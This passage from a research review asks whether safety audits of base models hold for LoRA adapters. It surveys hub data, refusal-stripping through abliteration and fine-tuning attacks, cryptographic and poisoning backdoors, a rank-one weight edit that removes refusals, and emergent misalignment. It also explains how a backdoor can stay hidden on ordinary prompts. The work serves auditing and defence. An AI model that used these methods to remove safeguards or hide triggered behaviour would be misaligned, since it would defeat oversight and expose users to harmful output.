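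Differences in naming may also inflate the number of mismatches. The check compares the base model's name in the adapter's configuration file with the name of the base under test. For Llama, the base under test was a copy uploaded by Nous Research. If the check required an exact match, an adapter that named Meta's own upload would have failed even if the weights were identical. Liu and colleagues were more lenient and also accepted quantized versions of the base.

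The result holds across three other bases. In further samples of 40 adapters each, four passed for Llama 3.2 1B, five for Llama 3.2 3B and three for Qwen2.5 7B. Across all five bases, 18 of 200 adapters passed, or 9%. The search ranking affects all of these samples, but it affects ordinary users in the same way.

An adapter on the wrong base can look normal in a quick test. Aharon and colleagues ran ten short prompts with and without each of their original Llama adapters. The adapter made for Llama 3 left the most likely next token unchanged on 80% of the prompts, compared with 60% to 80% for the four sound adapters. Yet adding the mismatched adapter to a merge of those four cut accuracy on school mathematics from 61.5% to 38.1%. The adapter's page on the hub described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named the correct base, so an operator could have caught the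 error by reading that one field.

### What one image service ran

Hub counts can't show which adapters people use or on which bases, but logs that Alibaba has released from a commercial image-generation service give some evidence of both. The service runs diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. These models use LoRA in much the same way as language models do, but they have different capabilities and risks.

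*Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) identifies 874 different adapters in the logs, which cover 24 days from 15 November to 8 December 2024. The main file contains 68,195 processing records, of which 22.3% loaded at least one adapter and 1.6% loaded more than one, with a maximum of six. A separate file lists 26,823 requests, of which 16.8% used an adapter. Zhang and colleagues could not match the two files because they cover different sets of activity and Alibaba anonymised them differently.

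Use of the adapters was very uneven. The most popular adapter appeared 1,321 times and the median adapter only five times. The top 44 adapters, about 5% of the total, accounted for 53.5% of all uses. An auditor who tested only those 44 would miss the other 830, which accounted for nearly half of all uses. Use was more concentrated in the language-model service in the LoRAServe study, where five adapters received over 70% of the requests for one base. In the image service, the top five received 19.7% of adapter uses.

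Of the 874 adapters, 78.7% appeared on only one base model and 786 (89.8%) appeared on no more than two. This is expected if people make adapters for a particular base and use them only there, but low use explains part of it, since an adapter that appears three times can't appear on more than three bases. Five adapters appeared on at least 18 bases each and were used an average of 187 times. Testing one of them on a single base would cover only one of at least 18 deployed configurations, and testing the bases without the adapter would cover none. The logs also record a scaling factor for each adapter in each request, so the number of configurations may be higher.

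Zhang and colleagues found that few of the possible adapter combinations were used repeatedly. The 274 adapters with at least ten uses could form 37,401 pairs, but only 68 of those pairs appeared together three or more times. In 90.6% of the requests with several adapters, all the adapters had the same most common base. An auditor with access to a service's logs could therefore start with a few dozen pairs instead of tens of thousands. However, the auditor could not tell from the logs which pair a customer might try next, and someone who wanted to cause harm could deliberately choose an unusual one.

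A list of popular configurations also goes out of date quickly. On average, 54.5% of the ten most requested base models dropped out of the top ten within 12 hours. Zhang and colleagues could not calculate the same figure for adapters, because the file that identifies the adapters has no timestamps.

The logs are nearly two years old and come from a single company. They record the workload but not the images, so they don't show how many adapters produced harmful material.

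### Adapters that add what the base lacks

Safety tests of a base model often check whether it refuses a request, but for image models the relevant test may be whether it can fulfill the request at all. A base that was not trained on pictures of a private individual can't reliably draw that person, however a user words the prompt. An adapter trained on photographs of the person can make this possible. An audit's finding that the base can't draw the person would still be accurate, but it would not apply to the base with the adapter loaded.

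404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users uploaded more than 5,000 image-generation models to Hugging Face that were designed to recreate the likeness of real people. All had previously been on Civitai, where people used such models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. The report does not give the number of adapters among these models, but LoRA is a common way to make them because it needs little data and computing power.

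Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, and users then moved their copies to Hugging Face. According to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*, Civitai also split into two sites in April 2026, one for general use and one for mature content, largely because of the same pressure. An adapter removed from one hub may still be available on another, so an auditor who surveys only one hub may miss it.

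An auditor could establish in advance that the base produces realistic human figures and sexual images, and that users can fine-tune it cheaply. Those findings would indicate that the risk exists. But no test of the base could have predicted which people these models would depict, because the victim's identity comes from the photographs that the adapter's maker chose.

### Models that no longer refuse

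Hubs also carry many language models whose makers have removed the refusals. The usual method is abliteration, which edits the weights that produce refusals. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, says Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cites research by NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, which found that abliterated models outnumber those whose guardrails were removed by other methods.

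Heretic, a free program, automates abliteration and can finish in a few minutes. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that users have downloaded those models 13 million times. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report, attributes these figures to Weidmann and mentions no independent check. The download figure is not a count of users, since one person or automated system can download a model many times. The 3,500 models probably overlap with the 6,000 on Hugging Face, so adding the two numbers would probably count some models twice.

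The Financial Times tried the program on Meta's Llama 3.3 and removed its guardrails in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. In tests with Alice, an AI safety company, modified models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The article does not give the number of prompts or the refusal rates before and after modification, so readers cannot tell how completely the guardrails were removed.

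Google told the newspaper that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch, and that abliteration is a known challenge for all open models. Weidmann said that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If so, an evaluation of how often the original model refuses harmful requests no longer applied to every available version of Gemma 4 by the end of release day. An evaluation of what the model knows would have stayed valid longer, because abliteration removes refusals and does not teach the model new facts.

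Neither report separates adapters from full checkpoints. One clear example of a full checkpoint in the June listing on Hugging Face is a modified Gemma 4 named "gemma-4-E4B-it-OBLITERATED", with about 236,000 downloads. It is listed at eight billion weights, hundreds of times as many as an ordinary adapter has. Many of the other modified models may also be full checkpoints, so the figures of 3,500 and 6,000 can't be taken as counts of harmful adapters.

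An operator who serves many customers from one base can keep out modified checkpoints by loading only approved bases, but this doesn't keep out an adapter that removes refusals. The hub counts show demand for models without refusals, but they don't show how often people use adapters to get them.

### Hidden backdoors

People who upload models that don't refuse requests usually advertise this, because it is why others download them. Researchers can therefore count these models by searching names and labels. The same kind of search would not find backdoored adapters, because someone who hides a backdoor in an adapter has every reason to describe it as an ordinary coding or medical adapter.

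None of these hub studies or news reports documents a confirmed case of a backdoored language adapter in public circulation. This is weak evidence that there are none, since the studies were not designed to find them. The filters Liu and colleagues used would accept a backdoored adapter if it had a licence, a standard file format and normal-looking numbers. The two checks Aharon and colleagues propose do not cover backdoors, and their ten-prompt comparison would not help much either. The four sound adapters changed the most likely next token on 20% to 40% of the prompts, and a backdoored adapter that behaved normally without its trigger could easily fall within that range.

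Researchers can't use the Alibaba logs to estimate how common backdoors are in image adapters, because the logs identify each adapter only by an anonymous code and do not include its output. An estimate would require them to take a broad sample of adapters, load each one on its correct base and look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. They would also need to know how often their method misses a backdoor, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a sample with no detections was clean or the search had failed.

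## What theory says about carrying a base audit over to an adapter

Theoretical results can apply to adapters that nobody has made yet, while hub surveys and service logs describe only existing ones. The known results let a base audit carry over when the update is extremely small or when the adapter does not act on the input. Outside those cases, theory gives an auditor little to rely on, and several results show how much a small adapter can change.

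### Small updates and the sensitivity bound

If ΔW is zero, the adapted model is the base, and every finding about the base carries over as long as the operator keeps the same settings. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models, which have a setting that makes them write out their reasoning before answering. For the model with 1.7 billion weights, turning this setting on raised the share of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8% without changing the weights.

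If ΔW is close to zero, the change in the output is close to zero too. To put a number on "close", treat the model as a chain of steps, some of which multiply by a matrix. Each step j has a Lipschitz constant Lⱼ, the largest factor by which it can enlarge the difference between two inputs. If f is the base and f′ the adapted model, then

‖f′(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ ‖ΔWᵢ‖ · ‖xᵢ‖ · (product of Lⱼ over all steps j after i)

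Here xᵢ is the vector that enters step i in the adapted model, and ‖ΔWᵢ‖ is the largest factor by which the update can stretch a vector. Each term is the largest change that one matrix's update can cause in that step's output, multiplied by the most that later steps can amplify it. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) proves a bound of this kind for weight changes in simple feed-forward networks, and *Don't Forget the Nonlinearity* (2025) proves a layer-by-layer version for changes to the functions between the matrices.

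The bound on an adapter's effect can be very loose because it multiplies the growth factors of all the later blocks. Suppose the smallest adapter that Aharon and colleagues examined, with an update size of 0.02, has its whole update in the first of 32 blocks, and the vector entering the matrix has length 10. The update can then change that matrix's output by at most 0.2. If each of the 31 later blocks can enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.1, the bound on the final change is about 3.8, and if each can double it, the bound is about 430 million. The model's choice between starting a refusal and starting an answer may depend on a gap of only a few units between two scores, so even a bound of 3.8 might not rule out a change in that choice. The bound is this loose even for an adapter with almost no effect, and the four adapters that passed the size check had updates about 50 to 800 times as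 large.

Even finding the constants is hard for real language models. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) points out that standard transformers are not Lipschitz by default, partly because of how attention and normalisation work, so no single finite constant covers all possible inputs. Developers can train a model to have a known constant, as *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) does with small transformers, but even then the bound rises rapidly with depth unless the training also holds the weights to a fixed size. Latif and colleagues train a model to stay near its starting weights, but they do not estimate the Lipschitz constant needed to turn that closeness into a limit on unsafe answers.

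*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) comes nearest to a usable guarantee. If a model is safe by a margin m, and L limits how quickly the relevant behaviour can change as the weights change, then any update smaller than m/L is safe. Scrivens tested this rule on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, using a rank-4 adapter of 147,456 numbers. The rule accepted 35.2% of the safe updates, but its guarantee depended on estimated values of L. With values of L derived mathematically, the guarantee held only for updates of up to 17,408 numbers. The rank-16 attention adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 780 times as many. The margin is also hard to define for a chat model. Scrivens measures it as the distance to the edge of an obstacle, which suits a machine that must avoid collisions better than a model that must refuse certain requests.

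Scrivens also calculates how many safe updates would be rejected if a classifier sorted the updates instead. Suppose a measured feature follows one bell curve for safe updates and another for unsafe ones, with the two curves one standard deviation apart. A classifier strict enough to accept only one in a million unsafe updates would then reject all but about 87 of every million safe ones. A feature that separated the two groups better would let the classifier accept more safe updates at the same strictness, but experiments are needed to find out whether real detectors have such a feature.

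A low rank does not make the bound tighter. Multiplying a rank-1 update by 1,000 makes it 1,000 times as large but leaves its rank at 1. Rank limits how many directions the update can use. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) notes that networks are much more sensitive to changes in some weight directions than in others. A small change in a few sensitive directions can therefore matter more than a larger change spread over many.

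### Inputs that the adapter ignores

The LoRA formula guarantees that a layer's output is exactly the same as in the base for any input x where A·x = 0, because the adapter only adds (α/r)·B·A·x to the base output W₀·x. In a rank-16 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 columns, A has 16 rows, so the inputs that satisfy A·x = 0 form a space of at least 4,080 dimensions.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a vector counts only if it avoids all 16 patterns completely. A vector pointing in a random direction has, on average, 16/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.4%, in the space spanned by the rows of A. The vectors in a working model are also not random. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes the rows of A by adding combinations of the vectors that entered the layer during training, so an adapter tends to respond to text that resembles its training data.

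An auditor could still use the guarantee on one prompt at a time by running the prompt through the base, recording the vector that enters each adapted matrix at each token position, and multiplying it by the adapter's A for that matrix. If every result is zero, the adapted model must give the same answer as the base. This is because the first adapted matrix receives the same vector as in the base and its adapter adds nothing, so the next adapted matrix also receives the same vector as in the base, and so on. An ordinary adapter will rarely pass this test exactly, and a pass on one prompt doesn't extend to other prompts.

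If even one result is nonzero, later blocks can receive vectors that the base never produced. For example, the adapter in block 1 might add a vector v when a certain word appears, and the adapter in block 20 might respond only to v. If the base never produces v, an auditor who applies block 20's A to the base's recorded vectors will get zero on every prompt and may conclude that this part of the adapter does nothing. But in the adapted model, block 1 produces v and block 20 responds to it. Attention also carries the change to later token positions, so a word early in a prompt can change how the model processes later text that the adapter would not otherwise have affected.

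To hide a backdoor well in an adapter, an attacker needs A·x to be close to zero on ordinary prompts and large on the trigger. The base audit's findings about ordinary prompts would then carry over almost perfectly, but they would provide no evidence about the backdoor, because the adapter barely changes the model's behavior on those prompts.

### Refusal and the rank-one argument

In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, which is kept as one vector per token position. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights and traced refusal largely to one direction in this running total. Erasing the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

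Call this direction u, and let it have length 1. If W is a matrix whose output goes into the running total, the part of its output that lies along u is uᵀWx. The following change to the matrix removes that part:

W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

Because uᵀu = 1, multiplying W′x by uᵀ gives uᵀWx − uᵀWx = 0 for every x, so the new matrix's output has no component along u. The subtracted term is the column u times the row uᵀW, which has rank 1. That is the lowest rank an adapter can have, so a LoRA adapter of any rank can represent the term.

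The change can also be small. If the squared entries of W were spread evenly over 4,096 output directions, removing one direction would change the matrix by 1/64 of its size, or about 1.6%. Neither low rank nor a small change to the weights is therefore evidence that an adapter preserves refusals.

An ordinary adapter may not reproduce the whole edit. Arditi and colleagues apply it to every matrix that writes to the running total, including the embedding matrix, which turns each token into the model's first vector. An adapter on the attention and feed-forward matrices doesn't change the embedding matrix. Finding out how many refusals would remain takes fine-tuning tests, because the algebra doesn't determine the number.

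*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. It compares the directions for 11 groups of prompts, ranging from hate speech and crime to questions too vague to answer. Most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Removing a single direction based on a mixture of all 11 groups suppressed refusals much more broadly.

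*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further findings. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from whether to refuse it, and may still represent the harm after a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. So an auditor's finding that the base recognises harmful requests could still hold for an adapted model that complies with them.

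These complications raise the rank that an attacker might need, though not necessarily by much. If refusal depended on k perpendicular directions, an attacker could put them in the columns of a matrix U and replace W with W − U(UᵀW), which changes W by a matrix of rank at most k. A rank-16 adapter could remove up to 16 directions this way. An auditor therefore has good reason not to extend a finding about refusals to every low-rank adapter, although the argument doesn't show that any particular medical or legal adapter removes refusals.

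### The rank needed to reach any model

Refusal is only one of the behaviours an adapter can change. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, ask how high an adapter's rank must be to turn a given base into any chosen target model.

Their proof starts with a simplified network that multiplies its input by one matrix after another and does nothing else. With two matrices, the adapted network differs from the base by

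(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂·ΔW₁ + ΔW₂·(W₁ + ΔW₁)

Each term on the right has rank at most r, so the whole difference can have rank up to 2r. With 32 matrices and rank-16 adapters, the limit is 512. Zeng and Lee prove that, if the matrices are invertible, well-chosen adapters can use all of this combined rank to approach the target. An auditor who sees "rank 16" in a configuration file is seeing the limit for each matrix, which is much lower than the limit for the whole model.

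For fully connected networks, which have nonlinear steps between the matrices, Zeng and Lee show that an adapter can reproduce any smaller target exactly if its rank is at least

(width of the base) × (depth of the target) / (depth of the base)

A deeper base needs a lower rank because several of its layers can together imitate one layer of the target. In a small test with a width of 16 and a base twice as deep as the target, the error fell to almost zero at rank 8, as the formula predicts. A base that had already been trained on the target's task needed a lower rank.

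A rank of half the embedding size is enough to adapt one transformer to match another of the same size. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has an embedding size of 4,096, that rank would be 2,048, or 128 times the common rank of 16. At that rank, an adapter for a square matrix stores 2,048 × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers, exactly as many as the matrix itself. The class of such adapters would be as wide as the unrestricted one that Hu and colleagues describe.

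The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Llama. Zeng and Lee leave out skip connections, which create the running total, because they make the analysis too difficult. They also assume square weight matrices that meet an invertibility condition, and they let the adapter change the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) as well as the matrices. They prove that a suitable adapter exists, but not that training would find it.

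An adapter can't be assumed safe because its rank is below 2,048. The theorem gives a rank sufficient for every target, but the rank a particular target needs depends on how far it is from the base. A model that differs from the base mainly in no longer refusing may be very near it, as the rank-one argument suggests.

### Capacity in bits and the size of a trigger

Another possible limit is how much information an adapter can hold. If a small adapter could not store a trigger and a response, its size alone would rule out a backdoor. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this capacity by training adapters to memorise random text. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possible tokens, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits per sequence. Random text contains no pattern to learn, so if an adapted model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter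 must have stored the other 404.

The table shows their results for a base with 2.2 million weights after the longest training. The last column multiplies the first two.

| What training changed | Numbers trained | Bits stored per number | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 | 8.8 million |
| Rank-16 adapter, attention and feed-forward | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| Rank-5 adapter, feed-forward only | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
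| Rank-8 adapter, attention only | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| Rank-1 adapter, attention and feed-forward | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |

Tan and colleagues also tested rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and found that the adapters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per number. From this they estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. They didn't measure a model that large. They consider the estimate a lower bound, because the amount stored was still rising when training stopped.

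A simple trigger needs very little of this capacity. Specifying a five-token phrase from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens takes 5 × 17 = 85 bits. A fixed 200-token response takes at most 3,400 bits, and less if it is ordinary prose that the base can already predict. The smallest adapter in the table could store both several times over, and the estimated capacity of the 7-billion-weight adapter is more than 20,000 times their combined size.

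This comparison is based on memorising random text, so it leaves out the work of checking every prompt for a trigger condition, and some conditions are much harder to learn than others. Another experiment by Tan and colleagues comes close to a trigger rule. They trained a rank-4 adapter to find facts in short personnel records, and mixed in questions whose answers were random numbers that appeared nowhere in the prompt. With ordinary supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, the adapter stored an average of 18.9 of the 26.4 bits in each eight-digit answer that appeared four times in the training data. It also answered every held-out question about the ordinary records correctly, so a test of its main task would not have revealed the stored numbers.

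Reinforcement learning stored none of the planted numbers, because it rewards the model's own correct answers and the model almost never guessed one of the numbers. The training method therefore affects what an adapter is likely to contain, but an attacker can choose the method.

### What cryptography adds

Size doesn't rule out a backdoor, so an auditor has to look for one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings, a backdoor can be planted that no one with realistic computing power can find.

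Their most general result uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The checker treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise, the classifier behaves exactly as before.

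Even with access to the clean original, a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ. Comparing an adapted model's answers with the base's would therefore fail against a backdoor of this type. Someone who can read the weights still can't produce a trigger, but might notice that the model contains a signature checker, because the construction is not designed to hide it.

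Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that remain hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. These work only in certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these numbers with others that look equally random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the network honestly. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. However, anyone who sees an original input alongside its triggered version can work out the secret and use it on other inputs.

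These proofs rest on several assumptions that don't match a LoRA adapter on a language model. They concern classifiers, not models that write text. The attacker builds the whole model, and in the signature construction adds a circuit that runs beside the original network. An adapter can only add low-rank changes to existing matrices, and the proofs do not show that a signature checker fits within that limit. The hidden version needs a layer of random weights that training leaves unchanged, whereas developers train every layer of a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The signature result still gives strong reason to doubt that black-box tests could ever prove an adapter clean, but it doesn't establish that an adapter with an undetectable backdoor exists.

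*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a more encouraging result for poisoning, a common type of attack in which the attacker adds examples of the trigger and the desired response to the training data and then trains the model normally. If the model learns the trigger rule well enough to apply it to new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

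Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers. In the learnable case, the trigger was a high number in one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models recognised new cases with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. In the hard case, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. Accuracy then stayed at about 50% for both sides, no better than guessing, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

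The defender in this proof starts with labelled examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. An auditor who has downloaded an unfamiliar adapter has no such examples, and may not know whether there is a backdoor to reconstruct. The proof also covers only backdoors that enter through the labels of training data. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights, which places their backdoor outside the proof. An adapter file contains only the final weights, so the person who downloads it can't easily tell whether they were trained or written in by hand.

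## Tests that fine-tune a model to see whether its safeguards last

Algebra shows that a rank-1 change can be enough to suppress refusals, but measuring how many refusals remain requires training real adapters. A fine-tuning stress test does this as part of the base audit. The auditor trains adapters, or retrains the whole model, to defeat the base's safeguards, then reports which safeguards survived and how much effort went into the attempt. The result is evidence about many adapters at once.

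### What a failed attack proves

A stress test starts from a claim about the base model, for example that it refuses harmful requests. The auditor sets limits on the training data, the number of training steps, the methods and the number of settings to try, then fine-tunes the base within those limits and repeats its safety tests on each adapted model. A good test also measures how well each model does ordinary tasks, because a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense is of little use to an attacker.

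Let H(ΔW) be the harmfulness of the base with the update ΔW, let T be the set of updates the auditor produced, and let C be the class of adapters the claim covers. If every update in T belongs to C, then

highest H in T ≤ highest H in C

The auditor measures the most harmful result among the adapters tried, but wants to know the most harmful result any adapter could produce. One harmful adapter is enough to refute the claim that the safeguards last, whereas a low result shows only that those attempts failed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Deep Ignorance* that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst case, and they think it likely that other attacks would be more effective.

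What a test shows also depends on which weights the auditor trained. Full fine-tuning could in principle make any weight change that LoRA can, so a successful LoRA attack refutes the claim that the safeguards withstand either method. The result of a full fine-tuning attack, whether it succeeds or fails, doesn't show whether a LoRA attack would have the same result, because the two methods can arrive at different weights from the same data.

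### Early results on Llama 2

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested Llama 2-Chat 70B, then one of the most capable models with public weights. They trained a LoRA adapter on synthetic harmful instructions and answers, using one GPU and less than $200. Of 783 harmful questions in seven categories, the original model refused 744 (95%) and the adapted model refused 5 (0.6%). A human annotator read the adapted model's answers to catch refusals that a search for stock phrases had missed.

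The adapted model scored 0.63 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 0.62 for the original, so the loss of refusals was not visible in general test scores. The loss also extended beyond the subjects in the training data. Lermen and colleagues had left copyright violations out of that data, yet the adapted model refused only about 12 of 103 such requests.

Lermen and colleagues point out that Meta's detailed documentation of Llama 2's safety training doesn't discuss deliberate fine-tuning to undo that training. They hoped that future methods could at least guarantee resistance to LoRA "up to a certain rank". The rank-one argument suggests that, for refusals, such a guarantee might not be possible even at rank one.

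A second early study, by Qi and colleagues (2023), is usually cited for accidental damage to safeguards. According to Lermen and colleagues, it found that a tiny harmful dataset could undo safety training through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, where customers never see the weights, and that harmless data could also weaken safety. So by late 2023, an audit of the base model could not be assumed to hold for a fine-tuned version, even if the weights were hidden or the customer meant no harm.

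### Deliberate attacks on current open models

The early studies are hard to compare because each used its own data and scoring. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran the same nine attacks on 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, and the ninth alters the model's internal vectors while the model runs. The ​paper scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

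For every pair of model and attack, they tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Testing only one setting can be misleading. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports that removing Llama 3's safeguards took a higher learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) than removing Llama 2's, even though Llama 3 was less safe to begin with. An auditor who used only the lower rate might have concluded that Llama 3's safeguards last.

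The table shows the average score across models for the six attacks that fine-tune on harmful data. Jailbreak-tuning combines harmful training examples with the kinds of prompts people use to get around refusals.

| Attack | Mean harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | 0.76 |
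| Jailbreak-tuning, style | 0.76 |

Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. LoRA and full fine-tuning differ by only 0.01, so accepting adapters but not full checkpoints gives an operator almost no protection.

The limit on lost skill makes these scores more credible. When Hossain and colleagues removed it, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%, and a model that damaged may give little practical help. The check is fairly rough, though, because it uses only 560 questions. A model that scores 45% has a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, and the limit allows a loss of 4.5 points.

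A high score after an attack also doesn't always mean that the attack broke strong safeguards. Mistral 7B Instruct already scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it. Among the Llama 3 models, the instruction-tuned versions usually ended up with higher scores than the versions without that training. Both refused about equally often, so the instruction-tuned versions apparently scored higher because they wrote better answers.

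Larger models did no better in a smaller set of tests. A LoRA attack with 64 harmful examples brought Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The tests covered only two large models, with 30 settings tried on each, but the results are enough to rule out a general claim that larger models keep their refusals better.

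### Harmless data and accidental loss

Most people who train adapters want a better medical or coding assistant, so the effects of fine-tuning on harmless data matter more for most adapters on a server. Hossain and colleagues found that harmless data raised harmfulness with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, harmfulness averaged 0.35 across the two harmless-data attacks and 0.85 across the malicious ones.

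The 0.35 probably overstates what a typical customer would get. It comes from the same search, which tries 40 settings and keeps the most harmful one, whereas a customer who trains a medical adapter keeps the one that answers medical questions best. The result still shows that checking the training data alone can't guarantee a safe adapter. In their survey's experiments, Li and colleagues similarly found that purely harmless samples could weaken safety in models trained to follow instructions.

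Real datasets often contain a few harmful examples that nobody noticed. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) studied this in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. With identical training data, the LoRA versions were consistently less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones. After the researchers removed the harmful examples, the two versions were about equally safe, although this restored only part of the lost safety. They attribute the original gap to LoRA learning more readily from small amounts of data, and so picking up the harmful examples faster.

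This fits with *TamperBench*, where LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly tied when attackers used only harmful data and tuned each method to do as much damage as possible. LoRA may be riskier than full fine-tuning when harmful examples slip in by accident, but no worse when somebody intends harm. The evidence for the accidental case comes from older image models, so it needs testing on current language models.

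Neither these experiments nor the hub surveys estimate how many public adapters have lost safety by accident.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The training data typically contains bad examples from one field, such as harmful medical advice, and the model then gives harmful or hostile answers to questions outside that field.

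Very small adapters can produce emergent misalignment. In the 2025 workshop paper *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used rank-1 adapters on nine layers of Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix stores only 8,192 numbers.

A rank-1 update isn't necessarily weak, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes two set-ups for the same Qwen model, one with a single rank-1 adapter and an α of 256, the other with a rank-32 adapter and an α of 64. The original scaling rule divides α by the rank, so the first set-up multiplies the product of the adapter's matrices by 256 and the second by 2. If the large factor makes the rank-1 adapter effective, an auditor who prioritized these two adapters by rank would put them in the wrong order.

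*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates for three models, each fine-tuned on a single subject. The researchers asked each model 168 questions outside its training subject, eight times each.

| Training subject | Misaligned answers | Share of 1,344 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 | 34.5% |
| Sports | 367 | 27.3% |

The study also measured whether fine-tuning made the models favour misaligned answers that the researchers had chosen in advance. Each model's preference moved towards the misaligned answer in nine of ten held-out pairs. The medical model had written all of these answers, so the finance and sports models had shifted towards another model's bad answers as well as producing their own.

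At these rates, an auditor could find the problem with few questions. If 27% of answers are misaligned and the rate is the same for every question, ten answers will include at least one misaligned answer about 96% of the time. But the auditor has to ask about subjects outside the adapter's training data. A test of a medical adapter that contains only medical questions would miss misalignment that has spread to other subjects. A standard refusal test might miss it too, because the questions that expose it need not ask for anything harmful.

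Researchers are still discussing how general the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* asks in its subtitle whether emergent misalignment is a robust phenomenon, and its experiments test whether changing the order of training changes the outcome. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, treat it as a consequence of how models generalise, and isolate an internal representation of general misalignment that they suggest could help with monitoring. Whichever view is right, the demonstrations already show that a low-rank adapter trained on one subject can change behaviour on others.

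### Removing knowledge before the base exists

Removing a model's refusals gives access to what the base learned in training. If the base never learned a subject, an attacker has to add that knowledge through fine-tuning, which should take more data and training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models on data that contained very little about biological threats.

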